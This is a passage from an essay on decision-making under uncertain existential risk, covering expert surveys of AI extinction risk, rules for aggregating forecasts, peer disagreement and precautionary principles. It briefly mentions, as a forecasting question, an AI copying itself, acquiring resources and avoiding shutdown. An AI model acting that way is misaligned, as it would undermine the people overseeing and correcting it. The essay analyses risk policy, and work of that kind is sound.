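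That may be too pessimistic. If a safety argument contains a mistake, people are left with whatever they had reason to believe without it, which doesn't make a disaster likely. The strangelet scenario would still need all five of its conditions to hold. If each had an independent 10% chance, the risk would be one in 100,000. The conditions are not independent, since one error in physics could affect several of them, but the calculation at least gives a reason for choosing a low figure.

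Doubt can produce estimates that are far too high. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and, to avoid seeming overconfident, gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so the friend's is about 700 times too high. titotal calls this kind of error "humility bias".

Several independent arguments for safety are less likely to all be wrong than any one of them. A 2008 study gave three arguments that black holes made at the LHC would be harmless. First, they should evaporate almost immediately. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they should also be unable to lose their electric charge, and similar black holes made by cosmic rays would have revealed any danger long ago. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter or similar ones made by cosmic rays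 would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, the chance of all three being wrong would be one in a million. But a single error could undermine several arguments at once, just as a single event could disable several of a reactor's emergency generators.

CERN's own *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) found no basis for concern. Ord and colleagues thought the safety case was commendably thorough but should not be the final word. They recommended that other scientists repeat the calculations independently, and that one team look for dangers and another assess the risk.

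### Probability and confidence

Two probability estimates can be equal and still deserve different amounts of confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who distinguish three aspects of confidence: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI forecasts do poorly on the first two. The third, how much the estimate could change, often matters most to the decision.

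Suppose a $10 billion programme would bring $20 billion of benefits if the risk of a catastrophe is 1%, and that the benefits rise and fall in proportion to the risk. The government faces one of two situations:

- Decades of data show that the risk is 1%. Further study would achieve nothing, so the government should fund the programme, for an expected gain of $10 billion.
- The risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, and a study would reveal which. The average is still 1%, so funding the programme immediately would again gain $10 billion in expectation. But if the government waits for the study, it has a 50% chance of gaining $30 billion and a 50% chance of spending nothing, for an expected gain of $15 billion.

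Low confidence makes the study worth up to $5 billion in the second case. If the study were impossible, or if waiting for it would lose more than a quarter of the programme's benefits, the government should act immediately, as in the first case.

Low confidence in an estimate should also change a decision if the estimate is probably wrong in a known direction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who already worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters, so their average estimate may be too high. If similar groups had overestimated comparable risks by a factor of five, it would be sensible to reduce a 5% estimate to 1%. But that requires evidence about the size of the bias, and other biases lower estimates, such as the tendency titotal mentions to assume that the future will resemble the present. In the survey where changing the question format changed the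 answers from 5% to one in 15 million, at least one format produced a huge error, but the results don't show which.

If someone maximizing expected value can't learn more in time and doesn't know whether their best estimate of the probability is too high or too low, they should use that estimate, however little confidence they have in it. The estimate already reflects the poor evidence, so lowering it for that reason would count the same doubt twice. People who think the evidence supports only a range of probabilities need a different decision rule.

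Even a very wide range is sometimes enough to guide policy. Suppose a government can only narrow the risk to between 0.1% and 10%. A programme with a break-even probability of 0.03% is worth its cost even if the risk is 0.1%, and one with a break-even probability of 20% is not worth its cost even if the risk is 10%. The government needs a better estimate only for measures whose break-even probability falls inside the range.

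## What should a decision-maker do when experts disagree?

Expert estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction differ enough to support opposite decisions. In the 2022 forecasting tournament mentioned earlier, the middle 90% of estimates for this century ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. The earlier $10 billion programme, with its break-even probability of 0.03%, would be worth far more than its cost if the risk were 37%, but only about 1/300 of its cost if the risk were one in a million.

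### How far apart are the estimates?

The figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together specialists in dangers such as AI and pandemics and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). The 169 participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and could then revise them.

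The median AI specialist estimated a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster estimated 0.38%. A quarter of the specialists put the chance at 0.25% or less, and a quarter at 12% or more. Few people changed their minds much during the tournament.

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller study with 22 people it had chosen because they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Again, neither side moved far. Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut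 down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

The research group AI Impacts surveys a much larger population. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that for the latest round, the group emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The median respondent saw a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1% and 25%.

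The median in the 2023 survey was 5%, so it doubled in a year. But people tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. In the new survey, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the median only just reached 10%. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the newest figures, from a May and June 2026 survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

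| Study | Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI specialists | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Adversarial collaboration | Concerned group | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Adversarial collaboration | Skeptical group | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
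| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Published AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, with no date | 10% |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI experts | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2050 | 2% |

Averaging the last column would be a mistake because the outcomes and dates differ. A catastrophe as LEAP defines it could leave more than seven billion survivors, and "disempowerment" in the AI Impacts question could happen without killing anyone.

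### Who answers, and what the question says

Low response rates matter if worried people are more likely to reply. In the AI Impacts survey, 51% of respondents put the risk of disaster at 10% or more. If these researchers were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, they would be only about 34% of the people invited, and the median for the whole group would be below 10%. Even then, about a third of the field would put the risk at 10% or more.

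Nobody knows whether worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that misunderstandings have led critics to underestimate how robust the survey's methods are. Selection effects could also have made the sample less worried, because the survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies. They now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts drew on, and several of them have been among the most alarmed.

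Selection is easier to see in smaller groups. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the specialists had attended meetups of effective altruists, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a survey of people who came to an event at Harvard. Their median answer to a similar question was around 50%. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are a poor sample of any other group.

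Wording also has large effects. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the 5% median was for disaster from "future AI advances". Another version of the question covered only disasters that result from people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, even though this narrower kind of disaster can't be more likely than disaster from AI advances in general. Different researchers answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the two medians can't both be right.

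The latest survey has a similar inconsistency about dates. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but the date was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts does not fully understand the difference.

Even the people who run a survey can misstate what it asked. The Forecasting Research Institute originally reported that LEAP's experts gave a rapid-progress scenario a 23% chance by 2030. According to a correction to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the experts had instead predicted that 23% of the panel would choose this scenario as the best match for the state of AI in 2030.

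### Why do informed people disagree?

Experts and superforecasters disagree much less about moderate harms from AI than about extreme ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage, while superforecasters gave 70%. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists' median probability was between five and six times the superforecasters' for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and eight times theirs for extinction.

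*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 272 specialists in AI risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for each type of risk. The typical expected harm was around "substantial", the middle level, but the experts differed sharply on how much probability to give "catastrophic". They disagreed more about dangers with no historical record, such as AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Since the experts had read one another's reasons, simple misunderstandings are unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

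The study by Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. A very expensive cyberattack would meet that definition, so the study's average estimate of 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities over five years is not an estimate of extinction risk. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than other experts.

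Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into separate premises, then compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones. Of the 9,182 pairs of arguments, 7,526 had incompatible conclusions. Among the disagreements at the root of these conflicts, 40% were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values.

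The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how much warning people will have and whether people could recover from a mistake. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, and thinks people will develop countermeasures as they have for earlier technologies. For example, a personal AI assistant could block attempts at manipulation the way a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and modifying themselves, and argues that nobody gets a second chance after an existential failure.

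The study covers only guests one host chose, and people don't always state their real reasons on a podcast. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 arguments that the models extracted, but their check didn't cover how the models classified disagreements. The adversarial collaboration offers some independent support, since its participants talked to each other at length and also disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes.

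If this is right, evidence could in principle narrow the gap, which it could not do if the dispute were about values. But some of that evidence may arrive too late, because the clearest proof that a failure of control is unrecoverable would be failing to recover from one. The two groups in the collaboration were also much closer when the question covered a longer period and a broader range of harms. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction within a thousand years. Much of their dispute is therefore about how soon the harm could come and how severe it would be.

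### Does a record on AI progress show whom to believe?

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys have also brought forward the year by which they give machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest.

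This is a reason to distrust low estimates that depend on slow progress. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed LEAP's experts, their median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If someone accepts both figures, treats slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities, and raises the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 80%, their overall estimate rises from 3.6% to 8.4%.

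A correction of that size matters, but it is far too small to explain the 170-fold difference between the concerned and skeptical groups. Someone can be wrong about when an AI will solve hard mathematics problems and still be right that people will keep control of it. The specialists' Olympiad forecasts were closer, which is a reason to trust them somewhat more on the speed of progress. It is a much weaker reason to trust their judgement on extinction, which also depends on what a very capable AI would do and whether anyone could stop it.

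### Three ways to combine estimates

Suppose three equally credible experts put the risk of a catastrophe at 10%, 1% and 0.01%. A government could combine their estimates in several ways:

- The arithmetic mean is (10% + 1% + 0.01%) ÷ 3, or about 3.7%.
- The median is the middle estimate, 1%.
- The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability into odds, by dividing it by the chance that the event won't happen. The odds are 1/9, 1/99 and 1/9,999. The cube root of their product is about 0.0048, which is a probability of about 0.5%.

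| Rule | Combined estimate | Measure with a break-even probability of 0.3% | Measure with a break-even probability of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3.7% | Worth its cost | Worth its cost |
| Median | 1% | Worth its cost | Not worth its cost |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.5% | Worth its cost | Not worth its cost |

The choice of rule affects only the more expensive measure. This also holds for the two groups in the adversarial collaboration. Combining their estimates of 20% and 0.12% gives about 10% with the arithmetic mean and about 1.7% with the geometric mean of odds, both well above 0.3%.

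If each expert is equally likely to have the right probability, a decision-maker can take the arithmetic mean of their estimates, just as an unsure forecaster would average the probabilities they consider possible. The weakness of this method is that the highest estimate dominates. If the most worried expert said 90% instead of 10%, the mean would rise to 30%.

The median would stay at 1%, so no single person can distort it. This is useful if some respondents misunderstand the question or exaggerate to get attention. But the median can also fail to reflect real information. If just under half of all experts became certain of disaster, it might not move.

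The geometric mean of odds treats an estimate that is ten times too high and one that is ten times too low as equally large errors. It also gives the same result whether the government combines the estimates before or after the experts take new evidence into account. If a test result is ten times more likely when the catastrophe is coming than when it isn't, each expert should multiply their odds by ten. The geometric mean then also rises tenfold, to a probability of about 4.6%. The arithmetic mean gives 27.6% if the government combines the estimates before the update and 20.6% if it combines them after.

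This rule has often done well in tests on ordinary forecasting questions, but it gives extreme sceptics enormous influence. If the lowest estimate were one in a billion instead of 0.01%, the combined figure would fall from 0.5% to about 0.01%, and even the cheaper measure would fail. One answer of exactly zero would make the combined figure zero regardless of the other estimates, and seven people in the 2022 tournament gave that answer.

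If a government doesn't know which expert to believe, the arithmetic mean of their estimates seems the best starting point. The government should still check whether one or two experts are responsible for the result, and what those experts know that the others don't.

#### Averaging the wrong quantity

A decision-maker applying any of the rules should consider how effective an action would be as well as how probable the catastrophe is. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 10% risk but that a safety programme would remove only 0.1% of that risk, because advanced AI will be nearly impossible to control. Another thinks the risk is 0.1% and that the programme would remove 10% of it. They agree that the programme would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points.

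Suppose one expert puts the risk of a catastrophe at 10% and thinks a programme would remove 0.1% of that risk, while another puts the risk at 0.1% and thinks the programme would remove 10% of it. Both believe the programme would lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points. A government that averaged their estimates of risk and effectiveness separately would get 5.05% for each. Multiplying these gives a reduction of about 0.26 percentage points, roughly 25 times what either expert believes. The government would do better to ask each expert how much the programme lowers the risk, and average those answers.

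#### Errors that everyone shares

Averaging removes errors only if they point in different directions. If all three experts had overestimated the risk by a factor of five, their corrected estimates would be 2%, 0.2% and 0.002%. The arithmetic mean would then be 0.73%, the median 0.2% and the geometric mean of odds 0.09%. Only the arithmetic mean would still support the cheaper measure. If all three had underestimated the risk, every rule would produce an estimate that was too low.

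Asking more people doesn't help if they all rely on the same source. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the AI Impacts question. It warns that the answers are not independent, because the models probably echo their training data, which includes published polls of experts. Asking the models may therefore count the same poll twice. The same problem applies, to a lesser extent, to people who have read the same few books about AI risk or who work in offices where nobody takes it seriously.

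A government can at least consider the views of groups with different backgrounds separately before combining them. If the AI specialists and the superforecasters both support a measure, it matters less which group is more biased.

### Should people move towards those who disagree?

Philosophers have long argued about what to do when someone equally informed and capable reaches a different conclusion. *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) gives the example of two friends, equally good at mental arithmetic, who each work out an equal share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argues that both should become much less confident, since neither has reason to think that the other made the mistake. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) defends a general version, the equal weight view, on which people should give a peer's opinion as much weight as their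 own unless they have independent reason to think that one of them is more reliable.

Thomas Kelly rejected the equal weight view in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). He argues that if one person has assessed the evidence correctly and the other hasn't, their positions are not symmetrical, because the evidence supports the first person's view. Moving halfway would mean giving up a justified belief because someone else made a mistake. The equal weight view also seems to require its supporters to become less confident in it, since many capable philosophers reject it.

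Kelly's argument is a reasonable account of what the evidence supports, but it offers little practical help, because whoever made the mistake also believes they assessed the evidence correctly. If the participants in the adversarial collaboration had given each other's views equal weight, they would have ended up close together. They didn't, but that doesn't show they were irrational. Elga points out that people with opposing views on a complicated subject usually disagree about many related questions too, so they may not regard each other as peers. A skeptic may think the concerned group knows more about AI but is worse at forecasting, and the concerned group may think the reverse. This reasoning is dangerous because anyone could use it to dismiss their critics, on the grounds that the critics are wrong about so much.

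A minister who has no settled view is in a different position, since there is nothing to hold on to. They have to decide how much to trust each side, and a little trust in the concerned group goes a long way. Suppose the minister is 90% confident in the skeptics' estimate of 0.12% and gives the other 10% of their confidence to the estimate of 20%. Their overall estimate is:

(0.9 × 0.12%) + (0.1 × 20%) ≈ 2.1%

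This is enough to justify even the measure with a break-even probability of 2%. To reject the one that breaks even at 0.3%, the minister would have to be more than 99% sure that the skeptics are right. This result doesn't depend on the equal weight view, but it does require taking 20% seriously as an estimate that might be correct. A minister with good evidence that the concerned group exaggerates could give that estimate far less weight.

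### "Experts disagree, so do nothing"

This inference leaves out the cost of acting. The disagreement matters only for measures whose break-even probability falls within the range of estimates. One of Hanania's readers similarly argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction justify very similar policies. That is true of any measure that breaks even below 2%, but not of one that breaks even at 10%.

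Experts who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on how to respond to it. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, even though their estimates of the risk varied widely. They split almost evenly on the speed of development, with 34% preferring faster progress over the next five years, 34% slower progress and 29% the current pace. Expert opinion therefore supports funding safety research, but gives little support to either speeding up or slowing down development.

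A forecast of risk can also be low because the forecaster expects people to prevent the disaster, as when everyone expects an asteroid to be deflected. Another of Hanania's readers suggests that some optimists expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. If a government cited those optimists' forecasts as a reason not to regulate, it would remove the reason the forecasts were low.

### "Some experts are alarmed, so act"

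In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with humanity's future. According to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he said the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His warning and Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance within ten years received wide attention.

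Alarm among some experts is weak evidence of danger by itself, because large fields nearly always contain some alarmed people. If 10,000 researchers each had a one in a thousand chance of becoming convinced of a danger that didn't exist, about ten would become convinced. Journalists could interview all ten and none of the others. Hubinger's estimate is at least five times the LEAP median for 2050, even though he was predicting a worse outcome within a shorter period.

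Other specialists dispute the details. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that making a virus requires getting many steps right in sequence, so an AI's attempt would be more likely to fail than succeed (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). When Narayanan and Kapoor reposted their essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they argued that the new estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024.

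Still, insiders may have seen things that outsiders haven't. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving puts the chance of extinction at about half and Neel Nanda puts it at 10% or more. Palisade admits that the sample is unrepresentative, since it approached people through its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. The interviewees' estimates are a good reason to ask what they have seen and to give outside investigators access to it.

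The inference also doesn't identify which action to take. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work there directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Both are alarmed, but a government can't tell from their alarm whether to fund safety work inside the companies or to regulate them. That depends on how much each measure would lower the risk, and Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask the 272 experts they surveyed about this for individual measures.

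## Does a precautionary rule work better than expected value?

An expected-value calculation needs a single probability, or some way of averaging several. When experts disagree and the evidence is thin, a government may have only a range of probabilities, such as 0.01% to 10%, and no good reason to favour one figure within it. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require action against serious harm before anyone has shown that the harm is likely. Supporters think these rules work better than expected value when the probability is this uncertain, but the rules differ so much that some would approve a measure that others would forbid.

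### Three versions of the principle

The mildest well-known precautionary rule is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. It holds that governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. It doesn't treat uncertainty itself as a reason to act.

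A 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, went further. Its statement, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even without full proof of cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on the people who propose the activity rather than on the public.

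Each version combines a harm condition, an evidence condition and a remedy:

| Version | Harm condition | Evidence condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty is no excuse (Rio) | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures |
| Uncertainty justifies action (Wingspread) | Harm to health or the environment | Signs of a threat, without full proof of cause and effect | Take precautionary measures |
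| The proposer must prove safety (Wingspread's burden of proof) | Harm to health or the environment | The proposer has not yet shown that the activity is safe | Do not allow the activity |

A regulator can require proof of safety without requiring absolute certainty. The requirement gives companies a reason to study their products, which they might avoid doing if they could sell anything until someone proved it harmful. But it can also keep a dangerous product in use by delaying a safer replacement. Reducing Suffering's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* describes a hypothetical case in which paper mills could replace chlorine with a new bleaching agent at no cost. If the new chemical is probably safer, the mills should switch, but a rule that presumes every unstudied chemical to be harmful would make them wait years for tests.

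Someone who maximizes expected value can accept the Rio version without reservation, since a measure like the earlier $10 billion programme can be worth its cost at every plausible probability. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers such weak versions trivial, because he thinks everyone already follows them.

There is reasonable evidence that governments delay too long more often than they overreact, at least with pollutants and chemicals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asbestos, where regulators disregarded the danger for lack of proof that it caused lung disease. It also describes work by the philosopher Daniel Steel, who examined supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that governments often had not regulated at all. The regulations they did adopt were mostly limited and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin.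 These cases are weaker evidence about existential risks, where a remedy such as banning a field of research could be costly and hard to undo.

### Choosing the best worst case

Philosophers have tried to make the stronger versions precise with maximin, a rule that chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. It needs no probabilities, only a ranking of outcomes. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), illustrates it with two options. One leads either to $100 or to being shot, and the other either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities should choose the second.

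Maximin is much less attractive when the worst outcomes are similar. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. It would do so even if the second option had only a 1% chance of doing worse.

Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, most of which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls:

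- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The possible outcomes are realistic.

He argues that climate change meets them because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could bear the cost of stabilizing emissions.

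In *‘We simply do not know’* (2024), Sunstein disputes the claim about cost. Following maximin on climate change would mean spending heavily and immediately, and he expects higher energy prices to increase unemployment and poverty. Eliminating the worst cases for AI would likewise mean losing large gains in health, safety and income. He thinks the rule is close to trivial where people can avoid a catastrophe for almost nothing, since they obviously should. *A Core Precautionary Principle* is most convincing in these easy cases, but most disputes about existential risk are about whether the benefits forgone are small enough to ignore.

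*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule or formula captures precaution. It also argues that a handful of precautionary practices in navigation systems match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does.

#### Why maximin can forbid a rescue

Most measures against existential risk reduce the chance of catastrophe without ruling it out, and maximin handles such measures badly. In an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. The iron would harm animals that drink from the lake, which counts as −5, while the death of the lake counts as −12.

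| | Iron would save the lake | The lake would recover anyway | The lake would die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The worst outcome of adding iron is −17, because the lake might die anyway. The worst outcome of doing nothing is −12, so maximin selects doing nothing. Hansson accepts this as the precautionary choice.

For an existential risk, maximin leads to an absurd result. If an asteroid might hit the Earth, the worst outcome of a deflection mission is that it fails and everyone dies after paying for it. The worst outcome of doing nothing is slightly better because it avoids that expense, so maximin would rule out the mission however likely it was to succeed. Gardiner's principle avoids this result only because it requires an option that guarantees an acceptable minimum, and no option here does.

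The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret. An option's regret in a given scenario is how far its result falls short of the best result available in that scenario. Adding iron has a regret of 0 if it saves the lake and 5 in the other two scenarios. Doing nothing has a regret of 7 if iron would have saved the lake and 0 otherwise. The rule is to choose the option with the smaller maximum regret, which here is adding the iron. Minimax regret also gives some weight to lost benefits, which maximin ignores.

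### Deciding with a range of probabilities

A government can also apply worst-case reasoning to the probabilities instead of the outcomes. Under this rule, it calculates each option's expected loss at the worst probability in the range and chooses the option with the smallest loss. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* identifies ambiguity aversion as one basis for such rules. This is the idea that people without precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. Another basis is risk avoidance, which means giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known.

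Suppose a catastrophe has a probability between 0.01% and 10% and would cause a loss of 100 units. A policy would halve the risk but would itself cause a loss of 1 unit. The policy breaks even at a probability of 1 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 2%, which lies inside the range.

At the worst probability, 10%, doing nothing has an expected loss of 10. The policy lowers the risk to 5%, so its total expected cost is 1 + 5 = 6. The government should therefore adopt it. Other rules give different answers:

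| Rule | Figure for doing nothing | Figure for the policy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the highest probability, 10% | 10 | 6 | Policy |
| Use the lowest probability, 0.01% | 0.01 | About 1 | Nothing |
| Treat every probability in the range as equally likely (average 5%) | 5 | 3.5 | Policy |
| Treat each tenfold step in the range as equally likely (average 1.4%) | 1.4 | 1.7 | Nothing |
| Minimize the largest regret across the range | 4 | About 1 | Policy |

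The two averages show why expected value can't settle this case by itself. Under the principle of insufficient reason, someone who knows nothing about the probabilities should treat them as equally likely. But that could mean the risk is as likely to be between 1% and 2% as between 8% and 9%, or as likely to be between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 1% and 10%. Only the first interpretation supports the policy. This example supports Sunstein's claim in *‘We simply do not know’* that the principle is essentially arbitrary.

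The philosopher Greg Bognar argues that Gardiner's rule is redundant. He finds that wherever Gardiner's conditions hold, we would get the same advice by treating the outcomes as equally likely (the principle of insufficient reason) and maximizing expected value. Even if he is right about those cases, this method doesn't give a single answer when there are several reasonable ways to assign the probabilities.

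Some rules for imprecise probabilities are less pessimistic. One takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases, as the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed for choices without probabilities. Applied to the two ends of this range, it supports the policy if the worst case gets more than about 20% of the weight. Another rule permits any option that has the highest expected value for at least one probability in the range. It permits both options here, since doing nothing is better below 2% and the policy is better above it. This rule resembles Tarsney's proposal for tiny probabilities, and like that proposal, it gives a government little help in choosing between the two options.

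The worst-probability rule gives a simple answer. If a policy creates no new danger, it passes whenever the top of the probability range exceeds its break-even probability. But the top of the range is often its least reliable figure. Under the rule, the government should do nothing if the range ends at 1.9%, but one alarmed expert who stretched the range to 10% would reverse that decision, even if all the other evidence pointed to 0.01%.

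### When the precaution is dangerous too

Suppose the same policy could also add as much as six percentage points of risk. Ord worries about a side effect of this kind, the misuse of asteroid deflection. At the worst probabilities, the policy cuts the risk from 10% to 5% but then raises it to 11%. Its expected cost is 1 + 11 = 12, compared with 10 for doing nothing, so under the worst-probability rule the government should now reject it.

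Expected value can still favour the policy. If the government's best estimates are a 5% risk without the policy and half a percentage point of added risk with it, the policy's expected loss is 1 + 2.5 + 0.5 = 4, compared with 5 for doing nothing. The precautionary rule would still block this policy, which probably makes people safer, if there were any chance that the added risk exceeded four percentage points.

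The worst-probability rule at least selects one of the options, but stricter precautionary rules may not. One, formulated by the philosopher Martin Peterson, removes every option with any chance of an outcome below a set level. If the catastrophe falls below that level, the rule removes both the policy and doing nothing, because either could end in catastrophe.

The best-known objection to strong precaution is that every option, including inaction, creates some risk to health or the environment. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the principle is therefore paralysing, "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between". People who believe the principle gives clear advice are probably looking at only one of the risks. For example, a ban on nuclear power looks precautionary to someone who is thinking about meltdowns but not about the dangers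 of the coal plants that might replace the reactors.

Neil Manson makes a related objection in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002). He considers a "catastrophe principle" that requires a remedy for any activity that could be catastrophic, however unlikely the catastrophe. But the remedy could be catastrophic too. Someone who wants to cut emissions can describe a runaway greenhouse effect, and an opponent can describe an economic depression that ends in nuclear war. If a bare possibility is enough, both stories count equally. Balfour's Pascal faced the same difficulty in comparing invented stories about which shop to visit.

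### Can an evidence threshold prevent paralysis?

Defenders of precaution reply that these objections work only against rules that respond to every imaginable harm. Hopster, who defends a version of the principle for decisions about climate change, writes that everyone who works on the subject seems to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility. Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* discusses a version that applies only if a scientifically plausible mechanism connects the activity to a catastrophe, which would exclude both a magical mugger and a shop's calming blue packaging.

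Defining a plausible threat without using probabilities is harder. The philosopher David Resnik suggests asking whether a hypothesis fits existing knowledge, explains the evidence and has precedents. But he holds that a plausible threat may still be almost impossible. If so, the threshold excludes badly supported stories but may not exclude negligible risks. For example, physicists could describe and investigate a mechanism for the strangelet scenario, even though they had good reasons to think it would not happen.

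A fixed threshold also creates a sharp boundary between threats a government must act on and threats it can ignore. The economist Alan Randall avoids this with a precautionary rule in which the required evidence varies with the size of the threat and the kind of remedy. Weak evidence of a terrible threat might justify research and monitoring, while a ban would need stronger evidence. His rule fits the break-even formula, so it need not conflict with expected value.

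#### Steel's test of consistency

Steel also requires the harm condition, the evidence condition and the remedy to be proportionate to one another. According to a review of his book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this involves two constraints. Consistency means that a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that a government should choose the least costly of the precautions that the principle can consistently recommend.

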